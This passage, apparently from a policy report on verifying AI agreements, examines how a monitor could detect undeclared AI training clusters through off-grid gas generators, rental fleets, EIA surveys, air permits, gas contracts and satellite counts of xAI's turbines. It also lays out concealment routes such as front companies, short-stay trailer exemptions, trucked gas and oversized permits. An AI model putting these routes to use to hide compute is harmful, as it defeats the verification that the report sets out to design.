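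Oilfield companies run similar fleets. Many wells are far from the grid, and the electric pumps used in hydraulic fracturing need a lot of power, so these companies already had mobile generators and people who could run them on gas. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which began by supplying sand-handling equipment to drillers, entered the power business in 2024. In late 2025 it expected to operate about 2.2 GW by early 2028, much of it for xAI. Liberty Energy's 450 MW order from INNIO is part of the same trend.

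When one of these companies moves a generator from a well to a data center, no sale takes place, so a monitor who watches only sales will miss it. Oilfields also make a good cover story, since they are remote, have their own gas and often need power around the clock.

Truck-mounted turbines are the easiest machines to move, and renting one or two would be enough for 10,000 H100s. But a 30 MW turbine plant costs about $60 million at late-2025 prices, so a rental company will want to know where its turbines are going, and its lenders and insurers probably will too.

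A monitor would have more trouble with a rental company that the cluster's owner secretly controls. Such a company could openly buy 40 engines for its fleet, as rental companies do, without giving the manufacturer any reason to be suspicious. To catch this, a monitor would have to ask fleet owners where each machine is now and check some of the answers on site.

### Used turbines and old jet engines

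Used turbines come from closed power plants, canceled projects and owners who have replaced them. Fermi America, the developer of Project Matador, announced in July 2025 that it had acquired more than 600 MW of gas-fired equipment, including six Siemens SGT-800 turbines and some refurbished GE machines.

The manufacturer's sales records may show only a used turbine's first owner. The seller, the workshop that refurbishes it and the company that hauls it know more, but they may be separate firms in different countries. A monitor could instead ask every owner of a suitable turbine to report when it leaves the site. The list of owners would be long, though much shorter for turbines than for engines.

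ProEnergy's converted jet engines have an even less direct history. Thomas's tally includes 1,050 MW from ProEnergy, which is 21 generators, or about as many engines as five Boeing 747s carry. The original manufacturer sold each engine for use on an aircraft, perhaps decades ago. Airlines have to keep maintenance records for their engines, so a monitor could trace one until it left aviation. After that, the monitor would need ProEnergy's records.

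### Taking over another buyer's order

New turbines are sold out into the 2030s, so a place in the queue is valuable. A developer whose project has failed may be able to sell its place, or the finished machines, to a buyer who needs turbines sooner. No public source gives the size of this trade, but it could be large. If a tenth of the 75 GW of firm orders that SemiAnalysis tracks were resold, that 7.5 GW would be enough for 40 plants of 186 MW each.

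Most such transfers would still appear in the manufacturer's records, because the manufacturer has to know where to deliver the machine and who will hold the warranty. INNIO says that its customers cannot trade reservations. However, developers often set up a separate company for each project, and a buyer can acquire that company along with its order without changing the name in the order book. A monitor would therefore have to track changes in who owns the companies that placed orders, as well as transfers of orders between customers.

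| Route to the data center | Example | What the manufacturer's sales records show | Who knows the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power service company | VoltaGrid, 3.8 GW of INNIO engines | Sale to the service company | Service company |
| Oilfield or rental fleet | Solaris, about 2.2 GW by early 2028 | Sale to the fleet owner, perhaps years earlier | Fleet owner |
| Used turbine | Fermi America, over 600 MW | Sale to the first owner | Seller, workshop or hauler |
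| Retired jet engine | ProEnergy, 1,050 MW | Sale of an aircraft engine | ProEnergy |
| Resold order | No public total | Original buyer, or the new one after a transfer | Manufacturer, at delivery |

### Whether the intermediaries are easy to watch

Purchases may still be countable, because few companies own fleets this large and several of them are publicly traded. Solaris and Liberty, both listed in New York, tell investors how much capacity they own, have on order and have under contract, because investors value them on those numbers. A monitor could add these companies to its list fairly easily.

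The reply works well for gigawatt-scale clusters and less well for small ones. Investors want totals, so a company can satisfy them without publishing the address of each generator. American accounting rules require a listed company to disclose when one customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, but not necessarily to name that customer. The plant for 100,000 H100s would be about 8% of the fleet Solaris expects to have in 2028, so the customer renting it might fall below that threshold. ProEnergy and many brokers and local rental firms are private companies.

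A monitor would therefore need the fleet owners' internal lists of machines and locations, which the owners must keep to run their business. Getting those lists requires a law or the companies' cooperation. US law already requires owners to report many generators, and the results give some idea of how complete such a register would be.

### The American census of generators

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) conducts an annual census of power plants using Form EIA-860, which about 4,300 respondents have to file. The census covers plants with a total capacity of at least 1 MW, and operators of those plants have to include machines smaller than 1 MW, so dividing a plant into hundreds of half-megawatt gensets would not exempt it.

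EIA requires a report only if the generators, or the facility they are in, are connected to the local or regional grid and can draw power from it or deliver power to it. The same condition applies to planned plants. A 1 GW data center with its own engines and no grid connection therefore does not have to file, although a factory with a 1 MW engine and an ordinary grid connection does. Meta's El Paso site would not have to file during its first years if it opens off-grid as planned. Behind-the-meter plants at grid-connected sites do have to report, even if they rarely use the connection.

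The census would give a monitor most of what it needs to know about the grid-connected plants it covers. Operators report the plant's address and coordinates, its main business, and the type of each generator, with separate codes for piston engines, gas turbines, fuel cells and batteries. Gas-fired plants must also name the local gas company or pipeline owner that supplies them. If a plant has no permanent address, as might be true of truck-mounted turbines, the operator must add a note.

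EIA (2026) released its first annual data for 2025 on June 9, 2026, so a plant that opened in January 2025 could have been running for 17 months by then. But operators are supposed to report most planned plants up to five years before they open, and EIA also collects monthly updates on generators due to start within a year, so the delay matters most when an owner has not reported its plans.

The definition in an old version of the form has also exempted off-grid plants from a second federal program, the Acid Rain Program. It limits sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from power plants, and requires the plants it covers to measure their emissions and report them to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A July 2026 memo, *Clarification of Acid Rain Program Regulatory Provisions Concerning Islanded Power Generation Facilities* (Szabo, 2026), concluded that the program does not cover plants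 with no connection to the grid, because EPA's rules define a generator by reference to the 1990 edition of Form EIA-860, which applied to companies that supplied electricity mainly for public use.

One of the companies that had asked EPA about this was planning about 500 MW of turbines and engines to supply a data center owned by someone else. Power service companies use the same arrangement, and the planned capacity is more than twice that of the plant for 100,000 H100s. Szabo notes that the memo is not a final decision about any plant, that it does not address other parts of the Clean Air Act, and that state rules may differ. The plant would still need to meet those requirements, but its owner would report to one fewer federal program.

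### Form EIA-860S and the missing generators

The census misses some generators even among the plants it should cover. In *Backup Generator Data Integration* (2026), a February 11 memo, EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, wrote that the agency might be undercounting by "several hundred to over a thousand units", mainly backup generators. Some are left out because of their size and others because they seldom run. EIA had consulted other agencies and several states and found no complete source for backup capacity.

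The government wanted the information because electricity was short. In January 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright had called for the use of backup generators during grid emergencies, and the Department of Energy issued or extended 20 emergency orders around a severe winter storm. The government could not easily draw on generators missing from its records.

EIA's solution was Form EIA-860S, which it sends to the air permitting offices of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. Each office lists the generators it has permitted, with the permit number, owner, address, capacity, fuel and start date. It also has to state whether each generator is a backup and whether it is synchronized with the grid. EIA can then compare the list with its census and contact owners missing from the census.

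This is close to what a monitor would do, and the survey's terms would also suit one. According to EIA's *Supporting Statement*, the agency may publish the answers with names attached and share them with other federal agencies, including for law enforcement. An off-grid plant with a permit could appear on a state's list even though it doesn't have to file in the census.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which must approve federal surveys, cleared the form in one day under emergency rules. EIA sent it out on February 18 with a deadline of May 1. In a March notice, *Agency Information Collection Proposed Extension* (2026), EIA asked to continue the survey for three more years.

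The attorneys general of ten states and the District of Columbia opposed this, mainly on legal grounds, in *Comments of the Attorneys General of Maine, California, Colorado, Delaware* (2026). They argue that a state is not a person under the statute EIA relies on, which covers "persons owning or operating facilities or business premises". They add that forcing state officials to gather data for a federal agency could violate the Tenth Amendment, which limits the federal government's power to give orders to state governments.

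The practical objection matters more for monitoring. EIA estimated that each office would need five hours, and said permit data was mostly public but scattered. The State Attorneys General reported that collecting only what was readily available took from about 20 to more than 80 hours. Completing every field would take hundreds or thousands of hours per state, because someone would have to contact the owners. Their states generally have no data on a generator's capacity in megawatts, whether it is a backup, or whether it is synchronized with the grid.

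Those facts would distinguish a cluster's main power plant from a hospital's emergency diesel. The signatories wrote the letter to oppose the survey, so they had a reason to stress the burden, and 11 jurisdictions may not represent all 56. But they were describing their own files, and EIA gave little explanation for its estimate.

They do not dispute that EIA may ask the owners of generators directly. As a fallback, they suggest that states provide only names and contact details, and that EIA then contact the owners itself. A monitor could also use this arrangement, but it would need more information than the names.

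EIA had expected more than 90% of the offices to respond to the survey. In June 2026, EIA's *Survey Forms* still listed it as annual and mandatory. The survey's emergency approval expired on August 31, and neither EIA nor OMB appears to have announced whether the survey will continue.

### A survey of data centers

EIA could also find on-site power by asking data centers about it. In March 2026, EIA (2026) launched three voluntary pilot surveys, in Texas, in Washington state, and in northern Virginia and the District of Columbia. It asked 196 companies to each report on at least one data center. The questions cover energy sources, electricity use, site, servers and cooling. In a reply to senators, EIA confirmed that the pilots would also gather data on behind-the-meter generation and that a second round would cover at least three more states.

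The pilots were due to end by September 30, 2026, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). EIA plans a mandatory national survey afterwards but has not given a firm date. It has reason to follow procedure carefully, because in 2024 it used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency mines and had to stop after two mining companies sued.

The pilots would do little to find undeclared clusters. A company can decline to take part or choose which of its sites to report, and EIA can only write to companies it has already identified. A mandatory survey would fix the first two problems but would still miss companies EIA had not identified. It would help indirectly, because a reliable list of ordinary data centers and their generators would leave a monitor with fewer unexplained purchases to investigate.

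### What a monitor would inherit

These gaps are not evidence that anyone is hiding a cluster. EIA designed its census to describe the electricity system, which doesn't include isolated plants, and a backup diesel generator that runs a few hours a year is easy to overlook. The owners of generators missing from the census may not have broken any rule.

But a monitor that checked manufacturers' sales against the census, by subtracting every registered generator from every generator sold in the United States, would be left with possibly a thousand or more forgotten backup units, every lawful off-grid plant, and machines in warehouses or on their way abroad. The 42 engines of an undeclared cluster would be mixed in with these. Excluding diesels would remove most of the backup units but none of the gas-fired off-grid plants, which most resemble an undeclared cluster's plant.

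The off-grid exemption would be the simplest gap to close. EIA already has a suitable form, and the statute covers businesses engaged in "any phase of energy supply or major energy consumption", a phrase that doesn't mention a grid connection. If EIA dropped the grid-connection condition from its instructions, VoltaGrid and other operators of off-grid plants would have to report their plants' locations and machines each year. An owner who wanted to hide a plant could still refuse to file, so a monitor would need another record to compare with the census.

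## What permits and gas supply reveal

Air permits could be that other record. In the United States, the owner of a large gas-fired plant normally needs one before construction starts, even if the plant won't connect to the grid. The plant's gas also usually comes from a pipeline company that meters deliveries. Even an off-grid cluster can therefore leave records with both an environmental agency and a gas company.

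### Why air permits list the machines

A regulator cannot work out a plant's pollution from its total capacity, because two machines of the same size can have very different emissions. Applicants therefore usually state the make, model and number of their machines, the equipment that will clean the exhaust, and the hours they plan to run. Many must also model how the pollution will spread, which depends on the position and height of each exhaust stack.

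For Cleanview's survey, Thomas went through hundreds of permit documents, securities filings, utility filings and press releases. Permits were the best source for turbine models and capacities, which developers often leave out of their announcements. Cleanview used the permits to count 122 machines from Solar Turbines alone. Company and utility filings can add details missing from a permit, such as the customer's name or the planned grid connection.

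A permit can lead a monitor to a power plant, but someone would still have to find out whether the plant powers an AI cluster. The applicant may be a company nobody has heard of, and the agency regulates exhaust, so it has little reason to check what the electricity is for. An owner could describe the load as a cryptocurrency mine and still get the permit.

### The federal thresholds

The federal rules depend on a plant's potential to emit, which is the amount of each pollutant it would release in a year if every machine ran at full output the whole time. For gas generators, the pollutants that matter most are nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide. An owner can lower the figure by accepting an enforceable limit on fuel or running hours. States issue most of the permits and can set stricter rules of their own. Holbrook and colleagues describe five routes:

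| Route | Which plants it covers | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Short-stay exemption | Portable piston engines on site for less than 12 months | Nothing under the permit rules for stationary plants |
| Minor-source permit | Plants below the major-source lines | Get a state or county permit, with at least 30 days for public comment |
| Major-source review | 250 tons a year or more of any one pollutant | Install the best available controls, model the effect on local air and usually supply a year of monitoring data |
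| Review in areas with poor air | 10 to 100 tons, depending on how bad the local ozone is | Meet the strictest emission rate and buy offsetting cuts from other polluters nearby |
| Title V operating permit | 100 tons a year or more | Apply within a year of starting up, then monitor and report emissions |

A plant that uses its exhaust heat to drive a steam turbine faces the major-source review at 100 tons instead of 250, which gives developers another reason to run small turbines without a steam turbine.

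Holbrook and colleagues consider a 250 MW plant whose exhaust controls hold nitrogen oxides to 0.10 grams per kilowatt-hour. Running at full power for a year, it would emit 250,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.10 grams per kilowatt-hour = 219 million grams, or about 241 short tons (a short ton is 2,000 pounds). That is just under the 250-ton threshold, which the plant would reach at about 259 MW.

At the same rate, the 186 MW plant for 100,000 H100s could emit about 180 tons a year. It would need a Title V permit but would avoid the major-source review in most places, though not in Dallas or Houston, where the threshold for a major source is 25 tons. The 18.6 MW plant for 10,000 H100s could emit about 18 tons, so it would be a minor source even there. In Virginia, which requires a permit above 40 tons, it might not need a permit for its nitrogen oxides. Some California districts require controls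 on sources that emit 10 pounds a day or more, about a tenth of what the small plant would emit. How much a monitor could learn about a small cluster from permits therefore depends heavily on the state.

### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter is a campus near Santa Teresa, New Mexico, where Oracle is the tenant and OpenAI will use the computers. Its developers have sought permits for two different power plants, leaving an unusually full record.

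On November 17, 2025, they applied to build two separate gas-fired plants, East and West. The West application listed 34 GE TM2500 turbines and 20 Mitsubishi FT8s, totaling about 1,677 MW. That is more than six times the 259 MW in the example above, so staying under 250 tons would take much cleaner exhaust, shorter running hours or both. The East plant's machines could emit 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and the applicant asked for a legal limit of 248.9 tons, 1.1 tons below the 250-ton threshold.

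The New Mexico Environment Department decided it could not in practice enforce limits so close to the threshold. The applicant lowered both to 245 tons, and the department accepted the applications as complete and announced that it intended to grant them. The public then sent 7,155 comments. In March 2026, state environment secretary James Kenney approved a public hearing and moved the decision to July (Prokop, 2026, *NM environment officials will hold public hearing on Project Jupiter air permits*).

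The hearing on the turbines never took place. On April 27, the applicant withdrew both applications, and the developers announced they would use up to 2.45 GW of Bloom fuel cells instead. Yucca Growth Infrastructure filed a new application the same day, which the New Mexico Environment Department's *Administrative Record Index* (2026) lists at 648 pages.

Fuel cells cut the plant's nitrogen oxides by about 92%, from a combined limit of 490 tons to 37.2. But the New Mexico Environment Department's *Legal Notice and Preliminary Determination for an Air Quality Permit* still had to include the applicant's name and address, the type of fuel cell, and the plant's latitude and longitude to four decimal places. It also estimated emissions of 161.2 tons of carbon monoxide and 124 tons of volatile organic compounds. Although the plant has no flame, it will need a Title V permit because both figures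 exceed 100 tons.

The dispute then shifted from the machines to the hearing schedule and the gas supply. After Oracle met the governor, the department moved the start of the hearing from October 19 to about a month earlier, according to KSFR's *Project Jupiter air quality permit process paused* (2026). The department also had to overhaul its comment website after people submitted many fraudulent comments supporting the permit. New Energy Economy, a Santa Fe environmental group, asked the department to dismiss the application because the plant had no fuel supply, according to the New Mexico Environment Department's *Order* (2026).

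The group had a point about the fuel. The pipeline company Transwestern was due to start deliveries on August 15 but had no approved route by then. *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026) reports that Transwestern changed the date to February 1, 2027, after the state had twice refused the route. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027.

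New Energy Economy also took the case to the New Mexico Supreme Court. It argued that the hearing was premature without a pipeline, and that the hearing officer had rushed the process and denied its requests for evidence. The group called this "trial by ambush", according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Project Jupiter developers urge New Mexico Supreme Court to get permit process*. The court paused the proceeding on August 23 and refused on September 1 to restart any part of it. *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* (Salas, 2026) reports that the court unanimously lifted the pause and rejected the group's challenge on September 17.

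That did not settle the permit. In October, Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) described messages in which state staff noted that new modeling had doubled some estimates of pollutant concentrations. Oracle and Yucca then offered to limit the fuel cells' output, which would cut permitted emissions by about 35%. On November 5, the department and the developers jointly asked to delay the hearing (Gentin, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter air quality*, 2026). By then the campus had finished buildings but no electricity. The department had until November 23 to decide on the permit, but it does not appear to have announced a decision by early December.

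For a monitor, the offer to limit output is the most revealing part of the file. Oracle's press release on WebWire, *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%*, reports that projected greenhouse gas emissions fall from 8.8 million to 5.7 million tons a year. At full output, 2.45 GW of fuel cells would produce about 21.5 million megawatt-hours a year, so 8.8 million tons works out at about 820 pounds per megawatt-hour. A fuel cell emits that much at a heat rate of about 7,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, the upper end of the range for Bloom's machines. If emissions fall in proportion to output, the limit would be about 1.6 GW.

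Oracle says the limit does not change the campus's IT capacity, which Holbrook and colleagues put at 1.3 GW. The 1.6 GW would therefore cover the computers and a plausible amount of cooling. Even if Oracle had never announced the cluster, anyone with the permit file could have estimated its size to within perhaps 25%.

### The same technology in Texas

The developer of a proposed 560 MW plant in Texas, which would also use Bloom fuel cells, got a permit much more easily. Holbrook and colleagues found that the developer paid a $900 fee for a standard permit, which is available to any plant that meets conditions written in advance. The state received the application on December 19, 2025, and approved it 26 days later, on January 14, 2026.

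The plant's size explains part of the difference. At Project Jupiter's emission rates, 560 MW of fuel cells would release about 37 tons of carbon monoxide and 28 tons of volatile organic compounds a year. Those figures are consistent with the Texas regulator's conclusion that the plant was not a major source under either federal program. The state's rules and the amount of opposition to the project explain the rest.

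Even so, SemiAnalysis found the Texas plant because the developer had to file something. Fuel cells get a shorter review, which produces fewer documents and gives neighbors less time to object, but it still leaves a dated record of a 560 MW plant. AEP's 73 MW Bloom plant in Ohio also needed a state air permit, which the City of Hilliard appealed in November 2025.

### Where less becomes public

The short-stay exemption leaves the biggest gap. A portable piston engine that stays on a site for less than 12 months falls outside the permit rules for stationary plants, and that is long enough for many training runs. Five trailer-mounted gas engines could power 10,000 H100s under this exemption. If an owner replaces an engine with another that does the same job, the federal definition counts both engines' time on site toward the same 12 months, so the owner would have to move the whole plant each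 year or apply for a permit.

Only very small turbines qualify. A federal emission standard covers any turbine that burns at least 10 million Btu an hour, enough for about 1 MW of output. States have sometimes been more lenient. Mississippi exempted xAI's trailer-mounted turbines, and opponents are challenging that exemption in federal court.

Some states have also shortened their other reviews. Ohio's House Bill 15, a 2025 law, allows a behind-the-meter plant to get state approval within 45 days. Thomas notes that the law requires no public notice, hearing or consultation with local officials. The air permit is separate, so the machines may still appear in the air agency's files, but residents could learn of the plant much later. In Wyoming, some developers have avoided an 18-month siting review by building in existing industrial parks.

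Applicants can also black out parts of the public copy of a permit application. In December 2025, the New Mexico Environmental Law Center complained that large portions of the first Project Jupiter applications were redacted, according to Buffalo's Fire's *NM Environmental Law Center calls for greater access to Project Jupiter air* (2025). West Virginia residents made the same complaint that year about Fundamental Data, which wanted to build a gas-fired plant in Tucker County. Federal law lets companies withhold trade secrets from the public, but not emissions data. The permitting agency gets the full version, so redaction is a serious obstacle for journalists and market analysts but a minor one for a monitor working with the state.

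Company names in permit applications hide more than redactions do. The first Project Jupiter applications came from Acoma LLC and the next from Yucca Growth Infrastructure LLC, and neither name suggests Oracle or OpenAI. Oracle (2026) made its connection public by writing to the regulator in support of the permit and calling itself the project's "proud tenant", but the operator of an undeclared cluster would not write such a letter.

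That operator might also skip the permit, since it would already be violating an AI agreement. The permit files would then have no record of the plant. But state inspectors could visit and shut down the plant for operating without a permit, even with no evidence about AI. A monitor could look for such plants by comparing the permit files with lists of large gas customers.

### How much gas a cluster needs

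The Hubbard campus's gas contract provides 150 million cubic feet a day for about 750 MW of engines, or about 200,000 cubic feet a day per megawatt. The calculation below applies that ratio to the three clusters' average loads, excluding their spare engines.

Owners without a pipeline can have gas delivered by truck. A large trailer of compressed gas holds roughly 350,000 cubic feet, and a tanker of liquefied natural gas carries the equivalent of roughly 800,000.

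| | 10,000 H100-equivalents (17 MW) | 100,000 H100-equivalents (170 MW) | 1 GW of IT capacity (1,300 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas per day | 3.4 million cubic feet | 34 million cubic feet | 260 million cubic feet |
| Compressed-gas trailers per day | about 10 | about 97 | about 740 |
| Liquefied-gas tankers per day | 4–5 | about 43 | about 325 |

Ten trailers a day would not attract much attention in an industrial area. With ninety-seven, one would arrive every 15 minutes, day and night, and an empty one would leave just as often. The largest cluster would need a trailer every two minutes, which is hardly practical. Fuel cells would reduce the number of trailers by about a quarter because they use less gas for the same output.

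Newer chips make it easier to supply a cluster with gas by truck. If the efficiency trend has held, chips four years newer than the H100 could do the work of 100,000 H100s on about 26 MW, which about 15 trailers of compressed gas a day could supply.

Trucked gas is already normal in the business. According to Holbrook and colleagues, power service companies such as VoltaGrid truck compressed gas to sites still waiting for a pipeline and call the deliveries "virtual pipelines". A small undeclared cluster would therefore have a ready excuse for its trucks, at least for the first year or so. But trailers fill up at compressor stations that usually draw from a pipeline, and tankers load at the few liquefaction plants. The operators of these facilities bill by volume and have to arrange the trucks, so they know who is buying and can find out where the gas goes.

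### What pipeline companies and gas suppliers record

A gas account can give a monitor much of the information lost when a site leaves the grid. The gas meter at a cluster with its own engines shows the same high, flat consumption that an electricity meter would have shown. The daily volume also gives the approximate load. At 200,000 cubic feet a day per megawatt, a customer who takes 34 million cubic feet a day is probably running about 170 MW of engines. Factories that use gas for heat or as a raw material can look similar, so the monitor would also need to know the customer's business.

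A firm supply contract, which covers gas supply that the pipeline company normally cannot interrupt when demand is high, is more informative than a meter because the parties sign it before the plant starts up. Holbrook and colleagues explain that the contract sets a maximum daily quantity and names the points where gas enters and leaves the pipeline. A monitor could use these terms to estimate the plant's size and location. Interstate pipeline companies must also publish a quarterly list of their firm customers and contracted volumes. State rules apply to pipelines within a single state.

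New pipelines create still more paperwork. Texas developers need only the state Railroad Commission's approval for the line itself, but they may also need federal permits to cross water and agreements with landowners. Crusoe filed in its own name for a 16-inch line to its power plant at Abilene. Another Texas developer, Trailblazer Infrastructure, disclosed a planned 31-mile, $120 million extension in a local tax document. The developer of a private line cannot force landowners to sell, so a single refusal can change the route. Everyone along the route is likely to know about the project.

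Interstate projects take longer and create a federal docket. In Louisiana, Energy Transfer is building a 13-mile line to power plants that will supply Meta's Hyperion campus through the grid, and it plans to deliver the first gas 19 months after the federal filing. The line's customer is the utility Entergy, so a search of the pipeline's customers would not turn up Meta.

An owner can avoid a new pipeline by choosing a site that already has plenty of gas. A large ammonia factory uses tens of millions of cubic feet a day, and an extra 3.4 million for a 17 MW cluster next door could pass for higher production. An oil or gas field could also work, because the owner could burn the gas before it reaches anyone else's pipeline. Producers have to report their output to state agencies and pay royalties on it, but there might be nobody outside the field who measures how much the engines use. Neither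 option works as well for a 170 MW cluster, which would need 34 million cubic feet a day. That would be a large increase even for the ammonia factory, and few wells could supply it for long.

### Permits for plants that may never exist

Some permits are also for plants that nobody will build, which is one reason permitted capacity in Cleanview's survey far exceeds operating capacity. Holbrook and colleagues warn that a standard permit like the Texas one shows only that the proposed equipment meets the emission rules, not that the developer has a tenant, financing, machines or gas. A permit is cheap compared with any of these, and it helps a speculative project look serious.

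A permit can cover far more capacity than a project has contracted gas to run. The Hubbard campus's pending air permit covers 5,230 MW of machines, about seven times what its gas contract can supply. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that the developer may be planning more gas contracts, or may have applied for a large permit as a hedge.

An oversized permit could also help hide undeclared engines. If the state approves 5,230 MW and the owner declares 750 MW, later engine deliveries would look like the next phase of a legal project, and the owner would not need a new air permit for them. The extra gas would be harder to explain, because another 186 MW of engines serving a hidden 170 MW load would use 34 million cubic feet a day, bringing the site's total to 23% more than the current contract allows.

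## What satellites and aircraft can see

Counting generators from above can reveal undeclared ones at a site with a permit. Environmental groups, journalists and market analysts have counted turbines this way at xAI's two Colossus clusters near Memphis, where the company ran small turbines for months without air permits. This is probably the best-documented test of whether such machines go unnoticed.

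### Memphis, 2024 and 2025

In June 2024, xAI began converting a former Electrolux factory in Memphis into its first cluster, Colossus 1. The local utility could not supply enough electricity in time, so xAI brought in mobile generators. Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, writes in a letter to Musk that at least 16 turbines, with about 105 MW of capacity, were on site by June 12, 2024. The first computers started up that September, according to Cleanview's profile *Colossus 1 & 2*. The utility was still working on xAI's first requests for power in January 2025, according to *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk’s lofty* (Mathews, 2025).

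The turbines were public knowledge by August 2024, when a local newspaper reported that they needed no permits because they were temporary, but their number was much less clear. In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit covering 15. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit law firm, then commissioned a flight over the site, and photographs from March 31 showed 35. The mayor of Memphis had claimed that only 15 were in use, according to Willison, but SELC's thermal images showed heat coming from 33, as Gas Outlook reported.

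The county did not issue xAI's air permit for 15 turbines until July 2, 2025, so on the day of the flight xAI had no air permit for any of the 35 turbines. Some accounts, including those by Data Center Dynamics and the Federation of American Scientists, incorrectly describe the 35 turbines as exceeding that permit.

xAI began removing turbines after it received 150 MW from the grid, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months*. Satellite images from October 2025 and May 2026 both showed 12, which is within the permit's limit. But the first computers had already been running for about six months when SELC counted the turbines, long enough to finish many training runs.

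### Southaven, 2025 and 2026

The main building of xAI's Colossus 2 data center is in Memphis, Tennessee, but its electricity comes from turbines at a former Duke Energy power station in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that these turbines would not need permits, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months.

Pallone used court exhibits to reconstruct when the turbines arrived. On August 18, 2025, a consultant for xAI told the regulator that the company planned 16 turbines. Eighteen were on site by August 29, but on September 6 the consultant said the planned total was 17. The number on site reached 27 by early January 2026, 57 by May 9 and 60 in June. xAI says their combined capacity is 1,445 MW. Pallone is a critic of the company, but the later counts come from xAI's filings.

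Opponents had trouble keeping count of the turbines. When they sued in April 2026, they believed there were 33, and the regulator later confirmed 46. Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from May 13, while xAI's records imply there were 57 that day.

| Site and date | Turbines with an air permit | Number given by officials or xAI | Number others counted or documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, March 2025 | 0 (15 applied for) | 15 in use | 35 on site, 33 giving off heat |
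| Colossus 1, October 2025 | 15 | – | 12 |
| Southaven, late August 2025 | 0 | 16 planned | 18 |
| Southaven, April 2026 | 0 | 46 | 33 (plaintiffs' estimate) |
| Southaven, May 2026 | 0 | 57 | 59 |

The Southaven rows leave out the 41 permanent turbines that Mississippi approved in March 2026, because xAI had installed none of them by mid-May. The 59 turbines in the images are separate from the 41 on the permit, so the two counts are not comparable.

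Cleanview's count was off by only two, so turbines of this size are easy to count in a recent image, but getting the image in time is harder. In the 46 days between March 24 and May 9, xAI added 30 turbines totaling roughly 800 MW, which would be enough to power more than 400,000 H100s. A monitor who checked the site every three months might have missed the whole expansion.

Outsiders already knew about Colossus, though, because xAI advertised it as the world's largest AI supercomputer and neighbors at Southaven sued over the noise. Its history is good evidence that outsiders can count machines at a known site, but much weaker evidence about whether they would find an unannounced one.

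### The lawsuit over the trailers

The civil rights organization NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech over the Southaven turbines on April 14, 2026. SELC and the environmental law group Earthjustice represent the NAACP. The main claim, set out in Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, is that the plant is a major source of pollution and needed a permit before construction. In May, the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut the turbines down. xAI answered that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request.

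In June, the Justice Department asked to join the gas turbine lawsuit against xAI and have it dismissed, and the Defense Department called the data center critical to national security, according to DiGangi's *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (2026). The government also asked a federal appeals court to pause the case. xAI supported the request, telling the court that the US military relies on its Grok model for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

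Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the government could join the suit but not end it, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Four days later, the government filed a complaint asking the court to declare that the suit could not continue over its objection (Bot Mutiny, *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines*, 2026).

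On October 30, Brown also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brown found the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" and that the state regulator's opinion did not bind the court. Brown has not decided whether xAI must pay penalties, which could reach $124,426 a day for each violation. If the ruling stands, putting a turbine on a trailer will no longer keep it out of permit records.

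### Recognizing a data center from above

The Federation of American Scientists studied how to identify the parts of a large data center in ordinary satellite photographs. Most are recognizable when each pixel covers 50 centimeters or less. Gas turbines stand in rows facing the same way, with round exhaust stacks and square air filters. Backup generators are smaller, pale boxes lined up beside the building. Cooling towers have large circular fans on top. Chillers, which cool water by refrigeration, have many small fans that show up clearly only in images sharper than about 30 centimeters per pixel. A building of similar size with trucks and loading docks around it is more likely a warehouse.

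Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centers identifies them by a combination of three features: cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation. An undeclared off-grid cluster might have only the cooling equipment, along with whatever machines generate its power. It would not need a substation to connect to the grid, and an owner who only trains models could do without backup generators.

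Those machines may also be away from the data center they power. Photographed separately, the Southaven plant would look like a small power station and the Memphis building like a data center without a power plant. Medium-voltage lines connect the two, but an analyst would have to trace them to link the sites.

Satellites are best at spotting construction. In the Federation's case study of the 100 MW Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates, a free image with 10-meter pixels from October 14, 2024 showed the outline of the site and disturbed ground the day before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. In April 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August.

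xAI largely avoided that stage by using existing buildings. Colossus 1 was a factory, the main Colossus 2 building dates from 2023, and a third building was a logistics warehouse. A monitor looking for newly cleared land could have missed all three and would have had to notice the equipment outside instead.

### Engines, turbines and fuel cells compared

How visible a power plant is depends on its machines as well as its size. The table compares three plants of 186 MW, each enough to power 100,000 H100s. The waste heat figures are for a 170 MW load at the typical efficiency of each type of machine. The nitrogen oxide figures are the most each plant could emit in a year, based on exhaust controls for the engines, the rate alleged for xAI's first 27 Southaven turbines, and the permit limit proposed for Project Jupiter's fuel cells.

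| | Gas engines (4.5 MW) | Simple-cycle turbines (30 MW) | Fuel cells (325 kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of units | 42 | 7 | 572 |
| Likely appearance | Rows of containers, or a hall with many stacks | A few long units with large stacks | A field of cabinets on concrete pads |
| Waste heat from generation | 255 MW | 255–345 MW | 130–180 MW |
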